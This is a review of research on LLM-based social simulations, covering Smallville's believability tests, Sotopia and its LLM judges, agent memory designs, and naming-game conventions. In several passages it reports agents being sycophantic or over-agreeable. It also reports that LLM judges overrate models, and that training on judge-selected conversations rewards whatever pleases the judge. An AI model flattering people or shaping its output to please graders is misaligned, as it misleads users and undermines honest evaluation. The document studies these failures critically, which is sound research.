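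TrueSkill treats each ranking as a match and each source of answers as a player. It describes a player with two numbers: $\mu$, the estimated skill, and $\sigma$, which Microsoft Research, where the system was developed, defines as the degree of uncertainty about that skill. More matches usually make $\sigma$ smaller. Park and colleagues used $\sigma$, which was about 0.7 for every source, as if it were the spread of individual scores. If they had recruited a thousand raters with the same opinions as the first hundred, $\sigma$ would have shrunk and $d$ would have grown, although nobody liked the agents any better. (The figure is also hard to reproduce. The usual formula for $d$, applied to the published values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, gives about 12.)

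How much a player's performance varies from match to match is a separate quantity, $\beta$. As Herbrich, Minka and Graepel explain in *TrueSkill* (2006), the probability that player 1 beats player 2 is

$$P(\text{1 beats 2}) = \Phi\left(\frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}\,\beta}\right)$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the players' skills and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Park and colleagues don't state their value of $\beta$. The default in the TrueSkill Python package is $25/6$, or about 4.17. With that value, the gap of 8.68 points between the full design and the version without memory is about two standard deviations of performance. The full design's answer would rank higher than the memoryless one about 93 per cent of the time, higher than the crowdworker's about 88 per cent of the time, and higher than the answer without reflections about 70 per cent of the time. Memory clearly made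 a large difference, and reflection a moderate one.

TrueSkill ratings are also relative. Every player starts at 25 by default, and a win raises one player's rating while lowering another's. The full design's rating of 29.89 shows that raters preferred its answers to the other four sets, but those four could all have been unconvincing.

### Why the agents beat the human-written answers

The crowdworkers were impersonating a game character whose life they had just watched on a replay, and Park and colleagues meant their answers as a check of basic competence rather than as the best that people can do. The first author read one answer from each worker to make sure that it was coherent and in character, and had four sets replaced. A novelist would probably have done better against the agents, so the comparison does not show that the agents were more human than humans.

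A bigger problem is that there was no real Klaus Mueller to check the answers against. The raters knew him only from the replay and the memory stream, which the software and the same language model had produced. Their ratings therefore didn't measure whether a real sociology student would have spent those two days quite differently.

This does not count against the test as a test of believability. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) describes a believable agent as coherent and lifelike in context rather than perfectly human, and *Perceived AGI* (2026) likewise argues against equating believability with being as humanlike as possible. Park and colleagues set out to build characters of this kind and succeeded.

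Judging a simulation by how believable it seems becomes a problem when the simulation is supposed to tell us about people. In 22 of the 35 studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, subjective judgement was the only main form of validation. They point out that untrained people are bad at recognising AI-generated text, and that closer comparison often reveals differences that readers miss. Language models' replies are longer, more polite and more articulate than people's. Researchers can also easily design a test that agents will pass, for example by showing raters a text on its own instead of next to a human one.

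Raters may even reward some of these differences, because fluent, considerate and complete answers make a good impression in an interview, and real students may well give worse answers.

### Two days in the town

Park and colleagues also let the twenty-five agents interact for two game days and tracked how two pieces of news spread. At the start, only Sam Moore knew that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew about her party. By the end, eight agents (32 per cent) knew of Sam's candidacy and thirteen (52 per cent) knew of the party. (The preprint gives twelve (48 per cent) for the party; the later version counts twelve besides Isabella.) For every agent that claimed to know, the researchers found the conversation in which it had heard the news, so none of them had made it up.

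They measured relationships by asking every agent whether it knew of each of the others. Two agents counted as connected if both said yes. Network density is the share of possible connections that exist:

$$\eta = \frac{2|E|}{|V|(|V|-1)}$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of agents and $|E|$ the number of connections. Twenty-five agents can form 300 pairs, so the rise in density from 0.167 to 0.74 means that the number of connected pairs grew from about 50 to 222. The average resident knew 4 of the others at the start and about 18 at the end. Agents hallucinated only 6 of their 453 answers about other agents.

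Five of the twelve agents Isabella invited came to the party. Of the seven who stayed away, three gave a reason. The painter Rajiv, for example, said he was busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested but made no plan to attend.

Park and colleagues set up some of this in advance. They wrote the personas, including their jobs and existing relationships, and gave Sam his candidacy, Isabella her intention to hold a party at a stated time and place, and Maria her secret crush on Klaus. Without being told to, Isabella invited her customers and spent the afternoon before the party decorating the café, and Maria helped her and then asked Klaus to come along. To attend, agents had to remember the invitation, decide to go and turn up at the right time, and five did.

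We don't know whether a real town would have behaved this way. Park and colleagues had no human comparison group, and they report a single run, which took several days and cost thousands of dollars. For example, we can't say how many of twenty-five real villagers would have heard about the party in two days. It would also have been plausible if three had heard, or all of them.

The attendance figures show how agents can behave believably for the wrong reason. Four agents expressed interest in the party and then didn't go, as people often do. But while a person might stay at home out of shyness or because something better came up, an agent might stay away because the software failed to retrieve the invitation when it planned the day. Tom Moreno had a similar retrieval failure in his interview, when he remembered that he was going to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but wasn't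 sure that there was a party.

### What went wrong

Memory failures like Tom's were common. Rajiv had heard about Sam's candidacy but said he hadn't been following the election closely. Agents rarely invented whole events, but they embellished. Isabella knew that Sam was running and added, though nobody had told her so, that he would make an announcement the next day. Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *The Wealth of Nations*, a detail about the eighteenth-century economist that came from the model's training text.

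Other errors concerned places. Agents walked into shops after closing time. Some entered a dormitory bathroom while it was occupied, because dormitory bathrooms usually have room for several people and this one had room for only one. Park and colleagues suggest describing it as a "one-person bathroom", which would probably work, but someone has to notice the problem first. Knowing more places could also make an agent less believable. Many agents had lunch at the café at first, but some switched to the bar once they had discovered it, an unlikely place for lunch.

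Over-agreeable behaviour is harder for observers to spot than a man walking into an occupied bathroom. Mei Lin often greeted her husband John formally, asked politely about his day and ended by saying it had been good talking to him as always. Isabella's neighbours suggested ideas for her party that didn't suit her character, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, but she rarely said no. Eventually, when asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it.

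Park and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning was the cause, but the memory design may have made the problem worse. Isabella's conversations about other people's ideas went into her memory stream, which the software used to update her character description. A rater in the interview test would probably have missed the problem, since checking her answer about literature would have turned up conversations that supported it. Her behaviour was still inaccurate, because a person with her interests would probably have turned down some of the ideas.

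Agreeableness may also have affected the town's statistics. Agents that stop to chat and never brush anyone off should spread news and make acquaintances faster than busy or shy people would. That could partly explain why the average resident got to know fourteen new people in two days.

Later work found a similar problem in other kinds of agents. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between LLM agents, mostly about business transactions, to see how often an agent abandoned its role and mirrored its partner. This happened in up to 70 per cent of conversations, depending on the model and the setting. Advanced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, still did it in 32.8 per cent, and more reasoning effort didn't lower the rate. The echoing appeared in longer conversations, after seven or more turns, and requiring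 structured responses reduced it to 9 per cent. These rates don't apply to Smallville, because the agents had assigned tasks instead of a village life, but newer models still had the problem in late 2025.

Some researchers now look for these faults directly. *Sentipolis* (2026), a project on agents with emotions, uses an LLM judge with a believability checklist, which covers whether an agent is overly polite or sycophantic, repeats others without reason, confuses itself with someone else, or talks at greater length or more formally than people do. The checklist is a better measure of believability than an overall impression, but it still depends on a language model's judgement of how people talk.

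### Later memory designs

According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use Smallville's three-part score. The paper argues that Smallville's more important legacy is the principle that an agent manages its own memory, which has spread to the notes that coding agents keep for themselves.

The main changes since Smallville concern what happens to a memory after it is stored. Smallville's memory stream only grew. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) notes that reflection doesn't limit this growth, because it adds summaries without deciding which original memories to delete. The paper argues for making forgetting a deliberate part of the design. Memory-R1, one of several systems described in *Meta-Policy Reflexion* (2025), uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach a model when to add, update or delete an entry. A-Mem keeps its memories as notes,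 like a Zettelkasten, a box of cross-referenced index cards. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes systems that rewrite retrieved memories into a shorter text suited to the situation, and others that generate a memory without retrieving anything first.

Smallville's agents reflected when enough had happened, whereas in *Episodic-Semantic Memory Architecture for Long-Horizon Scientific Agents* (2026), a second language model consolidates the memory in the background after every exchange. The paper describes the Smallville score as suitable for recalling a conversation with John but insufficient for scientific work, where the details have to be right.

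A mistaken reflection can influence everything the agent does afterwards. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) recommends making an agent cite specific episodes as evidence for each reflection, which Smallville's agents already did in 2023. Citations make a reflection easier to check, but somebody still has to check whether the cited memories support it.

Most of these systems are meant for assistants and other working agents, which should remember as much useful material as possible. Better memory would have prevented Tom's confusion about the party and would make any agent more consistent with its own past, but it wouldn't necessarily make the agent more like a person. People forget invitations and misremember conversations, so an agent that never did would simulate them less accurately.

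### Accuracy in a case with human data

Online shopping provides the kind of record that Smallville lacked. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, used 31,865 shopping sessions by 3,526 Amazon customers who had agreed to the data collection. They showed a model the current page and everything the customer had done in the session, and had it predict the next action. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the customer's actual action exactly, including the words of a search or the product clicked.

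The best model that worked from a prompt alone, DeepSeek-R1, was right 11.86 per cent of the time. A much smaller model, fine-tuned (trained further) on real sessions with explanations written by another LLM, reached 17.26 per cent. On a second dataset, from 51 shoppers, the best prompted model reached 21.28 per cent and the best fine-tuned one reached 35.14 per cent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

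Exact matching is a harsh test because even the same customer might not click on the same thing twice, and the models saw only a simplified text version of the page, without the pictures that shoppers go by. The low percentages therefore exaggerate how badly the models did. The consistent differences in behaviour are more telling. Real customers searched almost three times per session and rarely used filters. Prompted models tended to stick with their first search, used filters too much and bought too often, whereas only 14 per cent of real sessions ended in a purchase. When one customer typed "tee conector", the fine-tuned model correctly predicted that the customer would next fix the spelling, while Claude predicted a click on a product.

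Lu and colleagues suspect that the models buy too much because developers train and test them on completing tasks. As with Isabella, a habit that is useful in an assistant becomes an error in a simulated person. A shopper who searches, filters and buys is believable, and the error appears only when someone compares the number of purchases with the real figure.

Fine-tuning brought the mix of actions closer to that of real customers. Lu and colleagues think LLM agents may already be good enough for testing a website's usability, but not for comparing two versions of a page, where small differences in behaviour can change the conclusion. They didn't have raters judge the same sessions for believability, so the study can't show how closely believability and accuracy are related.

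### How to test believability against fidelity

Testing whether believable behaviour is also accurate would take an experiment that measures both on the same behaviour. Researchers would run several agent designs in situations where they have already recorded what people did. Raters who hadn't seen the human data would rank the results for believability, while the researchers calculated how far each design was from the human record. If more believable behaviour is also more accurate, the designs that raters prefer should have smaller errors. This should hold even when only good designs are compared, because an agent with no memory is likely to do badly on both measures and could produce the pattern by itself.

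The raters should also see unlabelled records of real people among the agents' records. If they ranked the agents above the real people, as Smallville's raters ranked its agents above the crowdworkers, they would be rewarding something other than resemblance to people. It would help to include an agent deliberately made too agreeable. If raters scored it at least as highly as the others, their judgement could not be relied on to catch the error that Isabella made.

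Some studies already do parts of this. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) has three annotators judge a day in a town of eight agents, partly on whether the agents' emotions seem natural. A separate experiment in the paper compares how often agents and people fail to block a noise, depending on whether they could escape it earlier. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) models agents on the communication styles of real people, lets them talk to each other, and compares the conversations with real discussions and with those of generic AI agents. It also notes that the kind of fidelity needed depends on the question. Believability could be a fair guide to the tone of a conversation but a poor guide to what people buy.

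The group's behaviour would need its own test. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns that researchers tend to validate the individual agents and then treat the whole simulation as valid. For Smallville, someone could tell one resident of a real student dormitory about a party, count how many residents have heard about it after two days and how many turn up, and check whether those numbers fall within the range from many simulated runs. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* describes a protocol that could be used here, in which the simulation must first reproduce established findings and then predict new ones.

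## Can agents handle social situations as people do? Sotopia and later tests

The residents of Smallville rarely wanted incompatible things, and nobody compared them with people in the same position. Sotopia, a test environment from October 2023, addresses both limitations. It puts two characters in a short scene, gives each a private goal and scores how the scene goes. In *SOTOPIA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found that people achieved their goals more fully than GPT-4 on hard tasks, although human raters found the two about equally believable. Later models score higher, but most of their scores come from LLM judges, which are unreliable on some of what Sotopia is meant to measure.

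Handling a situation "as people do" can mean handling it as well as people do or in the same way. Sotopia's scores mostly measure how well an agent does. A simulation of people needs agents that behave the way people do, since an agent that wins every negotiation poorly represents customers who often pay too much.

### How an episode works

Sotopia has 40 characters and 90 scenarios. GPT-4 wrote them, and the researchers checked them by hand, discarding a tenth of the scenarios. Each character has an age, an occupation, a personality, values, some public information and a secret. Donovan Reeves, for example, is a software developer who enters coding competitions and secretly releases classified government information online.

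Both agents know the setting of a scenario, but each sees only its own goal. They may have to share a blanket on a cold night, agree on what music to play, or find out whether they have a friend in common. What they know about each other depends on their relationship:

- Family members, friends and romantic partners see each other's whole profile except the secret.
- Acquaintances see the other's name, occupation, pronouns and public information.
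- Strangers see nothing.

The agents alternate for up to 20 turns. At each turn, an agent can speak, gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or end the episode by leaving. With five pairs of characters for each scenario, there are 450 tasks.

In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100. The buyer's goal is to pay $80, and the seller's is to get $90. No price satisfies both, so one of them has to accept a worse price or there is no sale.

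Suppose the two are strangers. The buyer offers $65 and points out a scratch. The seller explains that the chair was his grandmother's and asks for $95, and they settle on $84. A judge then reads the episode and scores each agent on seven dimensions. The haggling and the buyer's scores below are invented.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge considers | Buyer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its goal | 7 |
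| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character | 9 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned anything new and important | 3 |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it kept its secrets and hidden intentions | 0 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship got better or worse | 1 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke any norms or laws | 0 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost | 1 |

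The overall score is the plain average, which here is $21/7 = 3.0$. That is better than it sounds, since the ranges differ so that a perfect episode scores only $40/7 \approx 5.7$ and the worst scores about −4.3. Averaging also lets a success offset a failure. For example, if the buyer had won the seller's sympathy by confessing a secret and got the chair for $80, a goal score of 10 and a secret score of −3 would have left the overall score unchanged.

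### GPT-4 as judge

Human raters need 10 to 15 minutes per episode, so Zhou and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could replace them. Paid raters scored about two hundred episodes without knowing whether a person or a model was playing, and GPT-4 answered the same questions about those episodes. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

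| Dimension | Models playing | People playing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secret | 0.22 | – |

GPT-4 judged fairly well whether an agent got what it wanted, but poorly whether it kept a secret. On most dimensions, it agreed less with the raters when people were playing, but this evidence is limited because only 42 of the episodes involved people. The raters agreed only moderately with one another, which limits how closely any judge could match them.

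GPT-4 scored more generously than the human raters, which a correlation between their scores doesn't show. It gave Llama-2, one of the weaker models, an average of 8.10 for believability, whereas the human raters gave it 4.28. For GPT-4's own performances, the averages were 9.28 and 7.63. GPT-4 and the human raters ranked the models in the same order, but someone who read only GPT-4's scores would have thought Llama-2 was believable.

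### People against GPT-4

For the human comparison, Zhou and colleagues picked the 20 tasks that were hardest for GPT-4. People played them against each other in 20 conversations and against GPT-4 in 40, without knowing who or what their partner was.

| Player and partner | Goal, judged by GPT-4 | Goal, judged by people | Believability, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a person | 4.85 | 5.25 | 8.48 |
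| Person with GPT-4 | 5.95 | 6.53 | 8.53 |
| Person with a person | 6.15 | 6.05 | 8.43 |

People scored higher than GPT-4 on achieving their goals, whichever judge scored them, but the two had almost identical believability scores. An observer could therefore find GPT-4 as convincing as a person and not notice that it was less successful at achieving its character's goals.

The comparison favoured people because it used the tasks on which GPT-4 had done worst. Choosing tasks this way tends to make GPT-4 look weak beside anyone else, partly because some of its bad results were bad luck. People beat GPT-4 on these tasks, but the gap over all 90 scenarios was probably smaller.

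The differences in how GPT-4 and people played are more useful to anyone building a simulation. GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn and people used 16.8. GPT-4 usually repeated the other speaker's point before answering, while people just answered. Zhou and colleagues attribute this repetition to training on human feedback. As a buyer with a target price of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering $454, so further haggling could only raise the price above its target. A person in the same position opened at $400 and often settled below $454. In a disagreement about music, GPT-4 suggested that each side choose a few songs, while people held out for what they wanted.

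A simulated market full of such buyers would have prices that are too high, and a simulated household would have too few arguments. But the people were writing dialogue for characters that GPT-4 had invented, so even their behaviour only approximates how people haggle over their own money.

### One writer or two agents

In Sotopia, each agent has its own prompt and doesn't know the other's goal. Many simulations simplify this by having a single model write the whole conversation. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects the results by running Sotopia's scenarios with one model writing both parts, with two separate agents, and with two "mindreaders", agents that could also see each other's goals and secrets. The table gives the average goal scores, as judged by GPT-4.

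| Model | Separate agents | Mindreaders | One writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

The single writer did best because it already had both characters' information. In one scenario, Donovan and Benjamin meet at a party and want to know whether they have a friend in common. Each has a list of friends, and only Jacob is on both. When one model writes both sides, the model has both lists, and after a little small talk Donovan says, "Speaking of friends, do you know Jacob?" A real guest would have to describe several friends first, and might never get to the right one. On average, the shared friend's name came up 13% of the way through the conversation with a single writer and 39% of the way through with separate agents.

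A single model writing both characters outperformed separate agents only partly because it knew both characters' private information. Letting the agents see each other's private information closed only a third of the gap for GPT-3.5, although it closed nearly all of it for Mixtral. A model writing both characters can also make them agree. In bargaining scenarios, 94 per cent of the conversations written this way ended in a sale, compared with 30 per cent of those between separate agents, which tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely.

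Human raters also found the single writer's dialogues more natural, because the separate agents were long-winded. A researcher who judged by believability would therefore choose the method that leaves out the main difficulty of dealing with other people, which is not knowing what they think.

Zhou, Su and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on the written dialogues to see whether it could learn social skills. When it again played a single character, it spoke more naturally and closed 93 per cent of sales, but it hardly improved at finding the shared friend. It had learned from the dialogues to guess a name early, but unlike their writer, it didn't know the answer. The rise in sales probably reflects agreeableness more than negotiating skill.

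This may have affected Smallville. The Smallville paper describes conversations, like the one between John and Eddy, in which each agent has its own prompt. But Zhou, Su and colleagues found that the project's initial code had one model write the whole exchange, and that a later version worked differently. If the published run used the initial code, the residents' readiness to pass on news and accept each other's ideas may have come partly from using a single model that had information about what both agents were meant to do. Zhou, Su and colleagues recommend that researchers always report which method they used and what information each agent had.

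### Training agents on the benchmark

Once a judge can score conversations automatically, developers can use its scores to train better agents. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, did this with Mistral-7B, a small open model:

1. GPT-4 invented new scenarios and goals that didn't overlap with those in the test.
2. Pairs of GPT-4 agents acted them out, and GPT-4 scored how well each achieved its goal.
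3. The researchers trained Mistral on the high-scoring conversations, so that it learned to imitate GPT-4.
4. The trained model then acted out scenarios with a copy of itself, and the researchers trained it further on the best of its own conversations.

On Sotopia's hard scenarios, human raters gave the small trained model 4.29 for goal completion and GPT-4 5.25. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gap almost disappeared, with 5.71 for the trained model and 5.89 for GPT-4. Compared with the human raters, GPT-4 overrated the trained model by 1.42 points and itself by 0.64.

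This is to be expected when the same judge selects the training examples and marks the test. Some conversations score well because the agent did well, and others because they contain something the judge overvalues, such as a warm announcement that both sides have got what they wanted. Training on high-scoring conversations reinforces both. The training did help, as human raters scored the model about two points higher than the original Mistral on both believability and relationships, but GPT-4's scores overstated the improvement.

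Later methods use reinforcement learning and score individual remarks. In Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, an agent first thinks about the situation and writes a strategy, then writes a reply that follows it. An LLM estimates the agent's progress towards its goal, from 0 to 10, before and after the reply. If progress rises from $s$ to $s'$, the reward is

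$$r = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{s' - s}{10 - s}\right)$$

Going from 6 to 8 covers half of the remaining distance to 10, so the reward is 0.75. If progress falls, the formula divides the change by $s$ instead of $10 - s$, and the reward is below 0.5. The method also allows for errors in the judge's scores. At each point in a conversation, the agent writes several replies. If their progress scores hardly differ, the differences may be noise, so the training rewards replies for following the strategy instead. The training also penalises an agent for repeating its previous turn.

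This raised the goal score of Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, from 6.71 to 8.78 over all of Sotopia and from 5.90 to 7.65 on the hard scenarios. GPT-4o scored 8.19 and 6.97, respectively. Models built for step-by-step reasoning did no better than GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1, for instance, scored 8.09 and 6.65.

The trained agent's score of 7.65 on the hard tasks isn't comparable with the 6.15 that people achieved in 2023. The people were dealing with other people, whereas the agent was dealing with GPT-4o, which was also the judge. An easier partner can raise a score a lot. GPT-4 scored 4.85 with people as partners and 5.89 in the tests by Wang, Yu and colleagues, where its partner was GPT-3.5 and the set of hard tasks was slightly different.

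Wang, Chong and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the rewards and GPT-4o for the test scores, so their agent didn't train on the final judge's own ratings. That is better than using one model for both, although two LLMs may well overvalue the same things. Three linguistics students also compared strategies and replies in 50 hard situations and preferred the new method's, but the alternatives were all other versions of the same trained agent. No people played in these tests, and the models compared date from 2025 or earlier. The human lead was measured against GPT-4, a 2023 model, and the newer scores don't show whether people would still outdo the best models of late 2026.

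### Forty episodes with the same partner

People usually deal with someone they have met before. In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, Goel and Zhu (2025) linked 40 episodes between the same two characters to test whether agents could use their shared past. In some episodes, one character asks the other to donate to a charity, and each new request is harder because the other has already given.

At first, the prompt for each episode included the full text of all earlier episodes. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 all became less believable and less successful as the history grew. They mixed up their current goals with old ones, took on the other character's identity or replied to things nobody had just said. GPT-4o declined fastest. People who played the same episodes with an LLM partner did well throughout.

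Goel and Zhu then replaced each past episode with a summary of 200 to 300 words, which covered what had happened, which negotiating tactics had worked and what the agent had learned about its partner. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 scored almost perfectly to the end, partly because most episodes didn't require memory of the others. When Goel and Zhu added five scenarios that required such memory, the agents stayed in character but their goal scores fell sharply, while people's stayed level. The summaries kept old conversations from confusing the agents, but didn't enable them to use what they knew about their partner as people did.

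GPT-4, which served as the judge, also overrated believability late in long histories, when the agents were repeating themselves or referring to the wrong conversation. Goel and Zhu gave it a checklist of eight faults and took 5 points off the believability score for each one, so two faults reduced any score to zero. The checklist helped, but when a person checked 50 episodes in which GPT-4 had found no blatant repetition of the agent's private goal, 17 contained it. Because the penalty is so steep, the resulting curves show how often the agents made a listed mistake more than how unnatural they seemed overall.

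### Games with a definite result

Games need no judge because their rules determine who wins. In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten models play 22 games, from simple choices such as the Prisoner's Dilemma to bargaining, bluffing and games with hidden traitors. Each model played every role against the others, in 4,588 episodes overall. The models ranged from GPT-5-mini to open models small enough to run on a laptop.

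Most results went into Elo ratings, as in chess. A player rated $R_1$ should beat one rated $R_2$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_2 - R_1)/400}}$$

In the hidden-role games, GPT-5-mini was rated 1139 and Qwen3-1.7B 857, which means that GPT-5-mini should beat Qwen3-1.7B about 84 per cent of the time. But no model was best at everything, so a single score for "social intelligence" hides differences between games and roles. Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in three games, including one about smuggling goods past a sheriff. In Resistance, where a team has to keep hidden spies off its missions, GPT-5-mini was the best model on the side looking for spies but only average as a spy.

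The games also directly measure secret-keeping, the dimension on which GPT-4's ratings agreed least with people's in Sotopia. In Chameleon, everyone except one player, the Chameleon, knows a secret word. The others each give a clue that should prove they know the word without revealing it, and then discuss who the Chameleon is. Five of the ten models gave the word itself as their clue in some games. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never did, but GPT-5-mini named it during the discussion in 70 per cent of its games and GPT-4o in 96 per cent. In one game, GPT-5-mini's players hinted at rugby with "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and then one of them explained that these clues all pointed to rugby. A Chameleon who was caught guessed the word 63 per cent of the time when somebody had named it, compared with 15 per cent otherwise.

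These players gave the secret away by explaining their reasoning, as a helpful assistant would. The prompt listed the Chameleon as a participant in the discussion but didn't warn the other players that it would read their messages, so a clearer prompt might have prevented some of the leaks. The study had no human players, so it can't show how often people would have made the same mistake.

### Two verdicts on LLM judges

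He and colleagues also used their games to test Qwen3.8-27B as a judge. The model scored each player in every transcript on Sotopia's seven dimensions. The researchers then took 15,501 pairs of players who had finished the same competitive game with different results. In 92.5 per cent of the pairs, counting tied scores as half, the player with the better result also had the higher judge score.

However, the transcripts included the results, so the judge had access to the outcome before it scored anyone. Excluding the goal dimension lowered agreement to 81.0 per cent but didn't remove the problem, because seeing who won may also lead the judge to rate the winner as more believable or better informed.

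A second study in 2026 reached a much less favourable result. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 5,702 social scenes, had pairs of models write the next reply in each, and collected 17,676 votes from trained human annotators on which reply was better. In one scene, Alex has just raised money for a company and meets Jamie, a former colleague whose employer is reorganising again. Jamie has joked about it, and the models have to write what Alex thinks and says next. The conversation can't be won, and no rule determines which reply is better.

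To test LLM judges, Wang, Wang and colleagues had three experts label 152 comparisons as a win for the first reply, a win for the second, both good or both poor. An individual human annotator matched the experts' label 84 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max matched it 43 to 45 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. With so small a sample, each judge's figure could be off by about 8 points, so the differences between the judges are too small to be meaningful, but the gap between them and the human annotator is far too large to be chance.

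The test put the LLMs at a disadvantage because it counted a judge as wrong if it slightly preferred the right reply but called both good, and because the human annotator had trained on the same guidelines as the experts. Even so, when these recent models had to explain their choice, their reasons matched the experts' in at most 25 per cent of cases, compared with 76 per cent for the human annotator.

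The two results are compatible because the judges had different tasks. In SocialGym, the judge read a finished game, often between players of very different strength, and only had to score the winner higher. In Social Arena, the judges compared single replies, often from strong models, and nothing in the text revealed which was better. The SocialGym result implies that an LLM can recognise success when the text states it, so it can reasonably judge whether a buyer paid $80 or $90. The Social Arena result implies that LLM judges can't yet replace people in assessing tact. Since Sotopia's overall score mixes both kinds of judgement, its goal scores are more trustworthy than its overall scores.

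Human annotators in Social Arena also complained more about what the characters did than about how well they inferred each other's thoughts and feelings. The models could often tell that Jamie was upset but didn't reply in a way that helped. Role-playing drew about as much praise as criticism, so a test based mainly on whether an agent stays in character would overrate its social skill.

### How to find out what the scores measure

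The simplest improvement would be to hide the result from the judge. He and colleagues could cut each transcript just before the winner becomes clear and have both the LLM and human raters score the players from the shortened version. If the judge's scores still predicted who won, the judge would be recognising good play rather than reading the result. In Sotopia, researchers could calculate a buyer's success from the agreed price, and test whether an agent kept a secret by asking its partner to guess it after the conversation.

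Social skill should also carry over to new partners. To test this, agents that score well with GPT-4o and agents that score poorly should both interact with partners who don't know the scores. Afterwards, the partners should say whether they got a fair deal and would want to deal with the same agent again. Some of the partners should be human, because GPT-4's scores for people were the least reliable in 2023. If the high-scoring agents did no better than the low-scoring ones, the benchmark would be measuring how well agents please an LLM.

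Even a valid measure of skill wouldn't show that agents behave like people. That requires comparing the full range of their behaviour, such as how low buyers' first offers are, how often they walk away, how long they talk and how often they are rude. In 2023, people scored slightly worse than GPT-4 on social rules in the hard tasks, so an agent that never gave offence would score higher but simulate people less accurately.

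## Do shared conventions arise among LLM agents?

A convention needs a group that is larger than Sotopia's pairs and meets repeatedly. Experiments since 2024 show that groups of LLM agents often settle, without a leader, on a shared name for something. It is harder to tell how much of this agreement comes from their interaction and how much from the model they share or its training text.

### The naming game

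Most of these experiments use the naming game, a many-player game related to Lewis's matching game. In the classical version, each agent starts with an empty list of words. The program repeatedly picks a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. Otherwise, the listener adds the word to its list.

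Here is how four agents could reach agreement in six meetings:

| Meeting | Ann's list | Bo's list | Cy's list | Di's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ann says "blip" to Bo | blip | blip | – | – |
| 2. Cy says "zorn" to Di | blip | blip | zorn | zorn |
| 3. Bo says "blip" to Cy | blip | blip | zorn, blip | zorn |
| 4. Cy says "blip" to Ann | blip | blip | blip | zorn |
| 5. Ann says "blip" to Di | blip | blip | blip | zorn, blip |
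| 6. Di says "blip" to Bo | blip | blip | blip | blip |

No agent saw the whole group or had more authority than the others. Luck decided which word won, since Cy could just as well have said "zorn" at the fourth meeting. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of meetings needed to reach consensus grows as $N^{3/2}$ in a group of $N$ agents where anyone can meet anyone. A group four times as large therefore needs about eight times as many meetings.

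In the version of the naming game that researchers usually give to LLMs, two agents choose a name at the same time from a fixed set. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its recent rounds.

### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran this game with groups of 24 agents and ten letters as the possible names. *Science Advances* published the study in 2025. Each group ran on a single model, either the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

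The prompt describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2". Both players gain 100 points for a match and lose 50 for a mismatch. The prompt also contains both players' choices and points from the agent's last five rounds, and the question of which letter Player 1 should pick. It doesn't mention a group or a change of partner. The software shuffled the ten letters for every agent in every round, so that agents couldn't agree just by picking the first one on the list.

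At first, few pairs chose the same letter. Several letters were about equally popular for a while, and then one quickly took over. Groups of every model except Llama 2 agreed on a letter by round 15. If a round has as many pairings as there are agents, as in the researchers' later work, 15 rounds is about 360 pairings, or 30 games per agent. Llama 3 groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups with all 26 letters to choose from.

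### A group preference that single agents lack

Some letters became the convention far more often than others, although any letter would work equally well. This can happen because individual agents already prefer certain letters. Given the whole alphabet, Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly chose A on their first move, and the groups settled on A. To test whether anything else was involved, Flint Ashery and colleagues gave agents only Q and M, between which the agents had no significant preference on the first move.

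| Model | First moves that were M | Runs that ended on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
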